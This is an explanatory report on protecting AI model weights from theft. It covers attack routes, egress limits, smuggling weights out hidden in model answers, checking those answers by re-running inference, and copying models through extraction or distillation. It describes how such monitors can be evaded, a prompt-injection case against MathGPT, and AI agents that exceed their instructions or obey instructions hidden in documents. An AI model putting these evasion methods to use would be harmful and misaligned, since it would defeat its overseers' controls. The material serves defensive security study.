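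In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* traces the breach to access Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. The group reached the model on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted security specialists use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. Meserole notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, so Anthropic had good reason to restrict it. The essay's account is second-hand, and it doesn't name the group or the contractor or mention any copying of weights.

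### Stolen access

The group that reached Mythos could use the model without having a copy of it. Many criminals now steal access to models in a similar way, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. They use stolen access keys and look for unprotected model servers, forgotten test systems, and gateways that connect a company to its paid AI accounts. Some of the discounted accounts sold on underground markets probably come from thefts like these.

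The operators of the agent that Symantec's decoy captured wanted free use of a model, but they had also instructed the agent to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The agent was also told to collect access keys from the systems it broke into, so each successful attack could give the operators access to more models for the next one.

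The owner of a hijacked model has to pay for the intruder's use until someone secures the server or cancels the key.

### Stolen government secrets

As far as the public knows, governments have lost far more than AI companies have. A later section, on whether sensitive data is safer in one place, covers the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management and the leaks by insiders with security clearances. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic espionage agency, lost something more like model weights.

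In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA. One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, and the NotPetya malware used it again the following month. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. It is still not publicly known who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. RAND counts US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It cites a report on the NSA's losses and another on CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained.

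Nobody could take the tools back once they were public, and the same is true of leaked weights. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw before the WannaCry attack, and computers with the fix installed were protected. A similar fix would do much less against a stolen model that could search for new flaws.

### How many thefts never become public?

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND, citing press reports on LLaMA and Mistral, wrote that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of the time had leaked irreversibly.

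The two findings are compatible if "theft" means breaking in and taking the file. In the Mistral leak, and probably also in the LLaMA leak, someone passed on a copy that the developer had chosen to share. In their work on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define unauthorised acquisition more broadly, to include cases where a person with legitimate access gives the material to someone who should not have it. Both leaks would count if the same definition applied to weights.

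None of the 2026 cases described above is a confirmed theft of weights. The group that gained access to Mythos is only known to have used the model, and LLMjackers generally run models on other people's machines.

A count of zero is still weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft enters the public record only if the victim notices it and somebody then reveals it. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice half of all thefts within a few years and that one in five of those becomes public. Only one theft in ten would then be on record. If there had been five thefts, the chance of having heard of none would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

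Nobody knows what share of attacks are discovered and made public, but RAND gives reasons to think it is low for attacks by states. Most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Frontier language models have been valuable targets for only a few years, so victims may not have discovered some of the earliest thefts yet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public.

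The lack of known cases is better evidence against theft by activists than against theft by states. If an activist had stolen a frontier model and published it, people would probably have noticed the files, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. A gang seeking a ransom would have had to contact the developer, although the developer might have kept quiet about it. A state would have no reason to reveal its theft, so the public might not find out for years.

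## By what routes could an attacker reach the weights?

Too few leaks of weights are on record to rank the routes by how often thieves have used them. RAND therefore looked at how attackers have got into other valuable systems, from banks to government networks, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. It may take an attacker all the way to the file, but often only gets them past one obstacle.

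### Building and scoring the list

The team took candidate attack methods from published work and from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, six who had national security jobs in government, and two who specialised in insider threats. For each method, the team looked for a real attack that had used it successfully, and it found one for the vast majority. It included a few methods because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, as with several attacks on AI software. It included others because more than one expert vouched for cases that are still secret. Outsiders can't check these cases, but a list without them would miss the methods that states hide best.

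The experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain. The scores also take into account the attacker's willingness to accept the risk. For example, an army could seize a data centre without much difficulty, but RAND expects that this would be enormously costly and probably provoke retaliation.

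These scores are expert judgements from 2024, and nobody has measured the real success rates. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. A frontier developer should be harder to break into than the average company in the exercise, although more people will try to attack it.

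### Getting in through software

Running unauthorised code means making a computer carry out an attacker's commands instead of its owner's. The simplest way is to exploit a known flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked companies between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Prompt updates protect against this kind of attack.

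Updates can't protect against a zero-day, a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. RAND found zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. It also cites *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which calculated that a median of five years passes between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same one.

Having dozens of zero-days is a separate vector on the list because it defeats defences that work against an attacker with one or two. Suppose a developer protects its weights with four independent barriers, each of which takes a different zero-day to get through. An attacker with two will get stuck at the third barrier, while an attacker with 50 may have one for every barrier and another for the software that detects intruders. China requires researchers to report such flaws to the state before they tell the vendor. The US government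 has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret and exploit it.

An attacker who has a real employee's password or key may not need a software flaw. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber by sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person (spearphishing) and talking their way past the company's second login check. They then used the stolen login to reach one of Uber's security tools and run code on more machines. According to RAND, criminals can pay about $400 a month for a service that gets past such checks. It is much harder to trick employees out of physical security keys, which they plug in or tap when they log in. RAND is particularly concerned about emergency access that lets a few administrators or lawyers bypass many of the usual defences.

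Attackers can also undermine the access control system, so that it lets them in while appearing to work normally. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in the machines it sold to other governments. Defenders can use several independent layers of security, so that compromising one does not give access to everything, and build the most critical checks into specialised hardware. RAND thinks that only a few states can break widely used encryption, but that a state that had done so could easily use the method 10,000 times a year.

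Attackers can sometimes bypass the security system. RAND gives the example of Microsoft, which in 2023 accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token covered more files than intended. The data included passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, and took up about 24 times as much space as Kimi K3's published weights. The main defence against this kind of accident is to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and check those systems' settings regularly.

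### Attacks on the AI software

AI developers build their systems quickly and rely heavily on code written by others, which gives attackers more places to look for flaws. Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use to run their models, had several flaws that let attackers tamper with models, reach sensitive data and use the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

An attacker could also reach the weights through the model itself if other software acts on its output. MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' math questions into code, and the application then ran the code. Someone found that a specially worded question could make GPT-3 write code that gave access to the application's private settings. Developers can reduce the risk by running such code in a separate, restricted environment and allowing only small, well-tested programs to access the weights.

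This category also includes model extraction and distillation, which use a model's answers to copy it or imitate it. A later section covers both.

### Isolated networks, buildings and suppliers

Armed forces often keep their most sensitive systems off the internet, but people can still carry data across this air gap. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. Researchers suspect that states were behind all of them. Air gaps also fail by accident. Many US classified networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert put the number of unintended connections at about 300 a year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many networks it covers, but it suggests that defenders should keep testing an air gap after building it.

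Computers also leak information through their power use, sound and radio emissions. Exploiting these signals is called a side-channel attack, which belongs to the same category as wiretaps and attacks on air-gapped networks. Many experts think a side channel is too slow to carry a whole set of weights, but it could carry the key that decrypts them. At one bit per second, stealing a 256-bit key, a common length, would take a little over four minutes, while stealing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take nearly 400,000 years. Defenders can shield the room, keep phones and other devices out of it, and add noise to the signals.

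Physical access makes many of these attacks easier. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected US Department of Defense computers from a USB device that, according to RAND, came from a car park on a base in the Middle East. Guards and locks help, but computers also need to block unknown devices. Encryption is not enough either, because an intruder can plant something that records the password when an authorised person next types it. In an extreme case, soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

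A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys or borrows. Hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds affected many other organizations, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. An AI company with excellent security could therefore still install attackers' code itself. Contractors can also provide a way in, as when attackers got into the US retailer Target through a heating and cooling contractor. Developers can ask suppliers about their security and keep an inventory of the software they use. Under RAND's strictest benchmark, they would use only hardware and software that they had made themselves or got from an extremely reliable source. A later section discusses components that corrupt a model instead of helping someone steal it.

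### People with access

Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Her recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America, so checking her bank account for bribes might not have caught her.

RAND warns that a foreign agency doesn't have to tell a recruit whom they are working for. It can pose as a journalist, an activist or a business partner, depending on what the recruit cares about. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might still copy a file for someone who seems to share their worries about AI. The experts in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence methods highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 upwards.

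Defences include training, programmes for spotting insider threats, and software that lets employees use a model without copying its weights. Reducing the number of people with access would also help. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or impractical.

They did agree that insiders were a serious risk and deserved much more effort. They also gave fairly similar answers about attacks on software, passwords and access controls. They differed more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and side channels and large collections of zero-days were particularly controversial. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

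The disagreement over how many attackers have dozens of zero-days matters a lot for defence. Most companies can manage with a few good barriers if only a handful of attackers do, but if many states do, a developer needs to assume that any software it relies on could fail.

Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. In its descriptions, RAND associates several methods mainly with states or with organisations of similar resources:

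- breaking the encryption that much of the internet relies on
- having access to large numbers of zero-days
- planting a backdoor in a widely used security product
- taking over a building with military force.

A company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered these attacks. But even a state may prefer to use a stolen password if that works.

### How small steps add up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real attack usually combines several vectors from different categories. For example, a developer might keep its main copy of the weights strongly encrypted in a guarded building. An attacker tricks an employee of a small supplier into giving up a password, then uses it to read some of the developer's internal documents. The documents mention an old research server where someone left a nearly finished copy of the model, and nobody has updated the server's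 software for a year.

Each step resembles a past attack. Target's attackers came in through a supplier, Uber's attackers found backups on a less secure system, and SamSam exploited old flaws. None of the steps requires a state attacker or physical access to the guarded building. The attacker would still have to get the file out, which the next section covers.

Three steps in a row should be difficult. If each has a 50% chance of success and the attacker gets only one try at each, the whole chain works 12.5% of the time. But the attacker usually has other options. If one supplier's staff are careful, another's may not be. With k independent ways to attempt each of n steps, each with probability p, the chance of completing the chain is

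[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ

With three ways to attempt each step, the attacker's chance of completing all three steps is 0.875³, or 67%. That chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted the defender, so monitoring is useful even when it doesn't block anything itself.

The same kind of arithmetic shows why strong security in one place cannot make up for weak security in another. Suppose attackers have a 40% chance of stealing the weights through software and an independent 30% chance of stealing them through an insider. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. If the developer spends heavily on software security and cuts the first figure to 1%, the total falls to 31%. Further spending on software security will hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the insider.

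### What AI has changed since 2024

When RAND collected its scores, it expected that language models would at first help attackers mainly by writing deceptive messages. AI models can now carry out much more of an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their follow-up in July 2026, but their expert workshop took place in May 2025, so even those ratings predate the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026.

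AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network gives some idea of how much skill an attacker can now buy. At the prices AISI quoted, an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget would pay for 11 test runs of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6, or about 840 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that completes the attack does work that would otherwise require someone closer to OC2, but not the work of an OC4 operation, in which 100 people spend a year on one target. Success on a simulated network also doesn't prove that a model could get past a company's security staff when they are watching for an attack.

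In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, so AI systems can already do more than complete exercises. But they still lack much of what a state brings to an OC5 operation, such as spies, legal cover and access built up over decades.

AI agents may be a greater threat to weights as insiders than as outside hackers. Developers increasingly let agents work inside their own networks, where an agent can have access that an outside hacker would need weeks to get. An agent that exceeds its instructions, or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, could do as much damage as a disloyal employee.

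AI probably lifts weaker attackers by about one grade, but only for some kinds of attack. It helps most in the five categories that deal mostly with software, passwords and access controls, which contain 20 of the 38 vectors. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn a Firefox security fix into a working attack for roughly $1,000, which would just fit into an OC1 budget. AI can also help with some of the other 18 vectors, for instance by impersonating a colleague or finding flaws in a supplier's code, but it can't break down a door or give a gang the legal powers of a state. A state with its own experts also benefits, since it can use AI to attack more targets at once.

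Defenders can use the same models, and can give them source code, network plans and logs that an outside attacker would first have to steal. RAND wants developers at its higher security levels to look for zero-days in the software they depend on, and AI makes that search easier. But a model's safeguards can hinder defensive work, as happened when closed models misclassified an investigation by Hugging Face's staff as an attack.

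Finding a flaw protects a company only once it installs the fix. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of Java software, became public in 2021, yet RAND reported in 2024 that 11% of Java codebases were still vulnerable to it. If AI finds flaws faster than companies install the fixes, some companies could become less secure, because each published fix shows attackers where to look.

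## Can limits on outgoing data stop weights from leaving?

An attacker who has broken into a server that runs a frontier model still has to get the weights out. The server normally sends out text answers, which are tiny compared with the model. A 500-word page is about 3,000 bytes, so two terabytes of weights equal about 670 million pages. The owner can therefore limit how much data may leave in a given time, called an egress limit, so that answers can still get out but copying the weights would be very slow.

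### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

T = S / (c × R × f)

S is the size of the file and R is the amount of data the limit lets out per day. The thief has compressed the file by a factor of c and can use a share f of the outgoing data without anyone noticing.

A two-terabyte file of weights can leave over an open one-gigabit connection in about 4.4 hours. Under a limit of 4 gigabytes a day, the same file takes 500 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves none for real users. A thief who shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size needs only about 31 days. If that thief can use only 1% of the allowance unnoticed, the theft takes about 3,125 days, or more than eight years.

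The owner can use this time to discover the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the owner has a fixed chance p of noticing it on any given day. The thief then finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Applied to the example, this gives:

| Compression (c) | Usable share (f) | Time needed | Thief succeeds if p = 0.1% | Thief succeeds if p = 1% |
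|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 500 days | 61% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 100% | 31 days | 97% | 73% |
| 16 | 1% | 3,125 days | 4% | almost never |

A slow theft may also be worthless by the time it ends. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who needed 500 days to steal a general-purpose model would probably end up with a worse model than anyone could download for free by then.

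Whether 4 gigabytes a day is a realistic limit depends on the number of users. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, that limit is enough for about 133,000 people. At the same rate, the 1.7 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil would need 51 gigabytes a day. A public chatbot with 100 million daily users would need three terabytes, which is more than the whole file in the example. At that scale, a cap on total traffic is of little use by itself, so the owner also has to make sure that a thief can use only a small share of the traffic.

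### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, along with other measures that brought the total to more than 100 new security controls. Many of the other controls followed established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered the egress limits more unusual and experimental. In its announcement, the company said that its security systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use.

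Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and did not publish a figure, so outsiders cannot calculate T. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. The limits were presumably not that low in May 2025.

Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step towards this. The security standard that these controls were meant to meet did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

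### How small can a thief make the weights?

A developer who compresses weights needs the model to run quickly while compressed. A thief can unpack the file after the theft and repair the model with further training, so they can accept much more damage from compression.

Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Their method replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared list of typical values, much as an image format can replace millions of colours with a small palette. After decompressing the weights, they fine-tuned the model and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

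| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The team calls this 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold. The repair training used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original model's training data. A model that started from random weights and received the same amount of training scored 25.6%, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the compressed weights.

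MMLU understates the damage. Compression raised the model's error on ordinary web text from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell by about a third.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160 times smaller, and the result was still numerically close to the original. But they lacked the resources to test whether the model could still answer questions.

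It is therefore sensible for a defender to plan for a 16-fold reduction, but nobody in this study achieved one on a model close to frontier size. Files that already use fewer bits per weight also shrink less. Kimi K3's published files use only about 4.5 bits per weight, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would make them about four times smaller, not 14 times. The result would be about 0.4 terabytes, which would still take 100 days to leave at 4 gigabytes a day.

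### Smuggling weights out in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues describe a thief who has taken over a server and can read the weights, but cannot enter the building with a drive. The owner inspects outgoing traffic and would notice anything that didn't look like a normal answer. So the thief opens fake accounts, asks the model questions and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

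The team based its calculation on a model like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each and 100 million daily users. It supposed that a thief could run up to 200,000 accounts before the owner became suspicious, that a tenth of each answer could carry hidden data, and that the thief could compress the weights 32-fold. With the highest values for accounts and hidden data, the formula gives these times:

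| What an average user receives each day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than the compression. A single image contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, and half an hour of video contains 37,500 times as much. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The strict limit would then apply to the language model's text output, and an attacker on its server could not use the bandwidth meant for video.

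Most of the assumptions favour the thief. Running 200,000 accounts is a large operation, and 32-fold compression is more than the team reached in any of its MMLU tests. The calculation also keeps the daily chance of detection at 0.1% however much data the thief moves, and it leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which the owner might notice. With text only and 32-fold compression, raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to 1% cuts the thief's chance of success from 83% to 15%.

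### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights themselves.

In the first, they fine-tuned a small model so that its weights had fewer patterns that a compression program could use. This made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, so a theft that took 31 days would take about 34 at most.

The second defence keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers, which is possible because some parts of a model only matter in combination. For example, the owner can replace 6 × 2 with 3 × 4 because both give 12. If the owner makes such changes regularly, a thief who copies a little at a time ends up with pieces that don't fit together. But the product is still 12, and the thief can use fixed quantities like this to work out how the pieces relate. The team confirmed that this was easy to do for a single layer. Recovering a whole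 model at once was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

The third is a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. The owner can add one to a layer in about a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. Brown and colleagues consider this the most promising of the three because it is effective and takes little compute. But it only helps after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the stolen weights. The team did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. They also used far less fine-tuning than the billion tokens of repair in the compression experiment.

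### Making the answers smaller

A developer can also compress the model's answers, so that a stricter limit does less harm to users. An ordinary compression program such as gzip reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce some kinds of text to about a tenth, because it can predict which words are likely and give them shorter codes.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) went further by asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the result, which shrank the answer to about 3% of its original size. They also tried a version of Twenty Questions in which a small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. Only the stronger model's replies have to leave the secure system, so ten bits go out instead of the thousands in a full answer.

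On problems that the small model had got wrong and the strong model had got right, this recovered 23–72% of the difference on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Much of the improvement seems to have come from giving the small model more time to think. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 28.6% on algebra problems, compared with 27.5% when the strong model answered them. On competition mathematics problems, it recovered 10.8% alone and 6.9% with the strong model's answers. Users would often notice that they were no longer getting the strong model's answers.

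Compression that preserves every word must also preserve any data that a thief has hidden in the choice of words. The permitted rate R can fall, but the share f that the thief can use may rise, so this compression protects against steganography less than the fall in R suggests.

### Checking answers by running them again

Reducing f requires recognising answers that carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does this by repeating the model's calculations on a separate computer.

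A model might give "large" a 60% chance of being the next word and "big" a 40% chance. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "large" if the number is below 0.6. A thief who controls the server could ignore the draw and choose "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. Both words would look natural, so a filter that searches for strange text would miss the message.

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a program can produce the same sequence again. If the owner records the seed along with the question and the answer, a second computer with the same weights can repeat the draw. If the number was 0.3, the answer should contain "large", so "big" would be suspicious. The second computer can check all the words of an answer in one pass instead of producing them one by one, so checking is several times more efficient than writing the answer. It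 needs to check only a random sample of the traffic, as long as the thief can't predict which answers it will choose.

The team describes the problem as a game. The attacker gets a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and must hide it in an answer. A "warden" sees the answer and the seed and may raise an alarm. If it doesn't, an accomplice outside tries to reconstruct the string, and the attacker wins if every bit is correct. A good warden rarely raises an alarm over an honest answer and keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to that of a random guess, which is 1 in 2ⁿ. The team can then calculate an upper limit on the data that even a very clever attacker could get past the warden, without guessing which trick the attacker will use.

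The warden can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order on an accelerator depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. The 0.6 in the example might come out as 0.6001 the second time. This changes the chosen word only if the random number falls between the two values, but in those cases the warden has to accept either word, and an attacker can hide data in the choice between them.

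About 2% of tokens in the team's experiments were such borderline cases. A 500-token answer would contain about ten, and if two tokens were acceptable at each, a thief could hide about ten bits in the answer. Without checks, a thief choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could send up to about 17 bits with every token. The team warns that the model is simplified, since an attacker might find questions that produce more borderline cases.

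They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real questions from a public collection of chats. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could get less than 0.5% of the possible hidden data past the check. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200 days in the team's example of a one-terabyte model. In the earlier example with 16-fold compression, an f of 0.5% would lengthen the theft from 31 days to 6,250.

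The number of false alarms this would cause is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. For every million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team might not be able to investigate 10,000 alarms one by one, although it could look for patterns across many answers.

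The 200-fold slowdown also depends on the owner preventing the attacker from changing the record of questions, answers and seeds, or taking over the computer that does the checking. An attacker who has already broken into one part of the network may well try to break into others. Checking also does not stop data from leaving by itself. The owner can hold back answers until they pass, which delays users, or investigate later, when some of the data has already left.

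### Can a developer afford strict limits?

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely interfere with legitimate use. Others thought the limits would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

The calculations above suggest that each side could be right about a different system. A model that sends text to a few thousand analysts releases so little data that a strict limit would hardly interfere with its use. A public service that produces video for millions of people has to release far more data each day than its weights contain. Training can be even harder to restrict. A company that spreads one training run over several sites has to move large amounts of data between them constantly, so a limit strict enough to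 prevent theft might also halt the training.

The disagreement also depends on how much an attacker can hide. RAND's experts gave their opinions before the study on inference verification, which strengthens the case for limits on text but did not cover images, speech or video. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both that study and the one on compressing answers, so at least one large developer is taking part in research on making limits stricter. Neither study shows that a company can run a popular service under such limits.

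Armed forces are probably better placed than most companies to limit outgoing data, because their classified systems have a known set of users, mostly handle text and already restrict outside connections. But a commander who needs a large batch of images in an emergency may want the limit lifted, and each exception gives an attacker a chance to send weights out.

### Ways around the limit

An attacker who controls the network might switch off a limit set in software, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that enforces it. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who gets the weights out faster by compromising 10,000 servers and taking a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a two-terabyte file, that is only 200 megabytes per server, so the owner has to limit the total data leaving all servers as well as the amount leaving each one.

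Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Compression makes the weights faster to steal over the network, and it also makes them easier to carry. At 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

A limit on one server also doesn't protect less secure copies elsewhere. A thief might copy an encrypted backup from a system with no limit and then need to steal only its key from the protected server. The key might be only 32 bytes long, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it from leaving, and it could also leak through a side channel.

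A limit on outgoing data also protects small files less well than large ones. At 4 gigabytes a day, two terabytes of weights would take 500 days to leave, but a 100-megabyte image-recognition model, which might be enough for a drone, could leave in 36 minutes. Many other military secrets are smaller still. The same limit would let out 1.3 million pages of text in a day.

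## Can a model be copied through its answers alone?

An egress limit has to let a model's answers through, since users are paying for them. Someone who collects enough answers can learn a lot about the model without breaking into anything. Model extraction means calculating some of the model's weights from its answers. Distillation means training a second model on the answers, so that it acquires similar abilities but has its own weights. The results are very different, although Lawfare treats the two terms as synonyms. In the best-known case of extraction, researchers recovered one layer of some older models. Distillation is a routine part of AI development, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between governments.

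### Recovering a single layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise weights from commercial language models through their public interfaces. They went for the last layer, which multiplies a list of h numbers, g, by a table of weights, W:

z = W · g

The result, z, contains one score for each token in the vocabulary. The attack relies on the vocabulary size being much larger than h. A tiny model might have a vocabulary of five tokens and h = 2. Every answer comes with five scores, but the model can only produce them by mixing the same two columns of W in different proportions. Once an attacker has two lists of scores that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a combination of those two, so h must be 2.

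In real models h is in the thousands. When the team tried the method on Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the correct value of h. The lists also reveal W, but only up to changes that leave the scores the same, such as doubling W and halving g.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team combined these features to work out the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only h and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

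The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, h is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations between the layers are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

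OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them. One defence the team suggested, refusing requests that use both features at once, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the adjustable scores would be safer, but developers use them to control the form of a model's output. The models in the experiment are now obsolete, and the 2026 campaigns described below targeted answers and hidden reasoning instead of weights.

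### What distillation passes on

A developer who distils a model sends it many prompts and keeps the answers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, in the usual way, but on those answers instead of human text. For a prompt p and an answer y, training reduces the error

L = −log P(y | p)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the whole answer. The student can have a different size and architecture. Frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

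A worked solution usually teaches a student model more than a bare answer, so a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is especially valuable. A developer can also have the stronger model mark the student's own attempts or write thousands of practice tasks. The student then learns by trial and error instead of only imitating.

A student model doesn't automatically acquire abilities that nobody asked the original model to show. Anthropic says it is also unlikely to acquire all of the original's safeguards. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled copies did not match the originals' full capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example. It comes close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but is far behind them in hacking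 and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes this gap as a possible sign of distillation. Tuning a model for those benchmarks could also produce it.

A developer using distillation must also train a capable model first. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by suspected distillers. If each contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could make a large difference in fine-tuning.

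Egress limits hardly help against copying a model through its answers. Those 16 billion tokens would take up about 72 gigabytes, so even a service limited to 4 gigabytes a day could send them out in 18 days. Distillation requires only accounts, but it produces a partial imitation rather than the original model with all its abilities, which a thief would get by taking the full weights.

### The accusations of 2026

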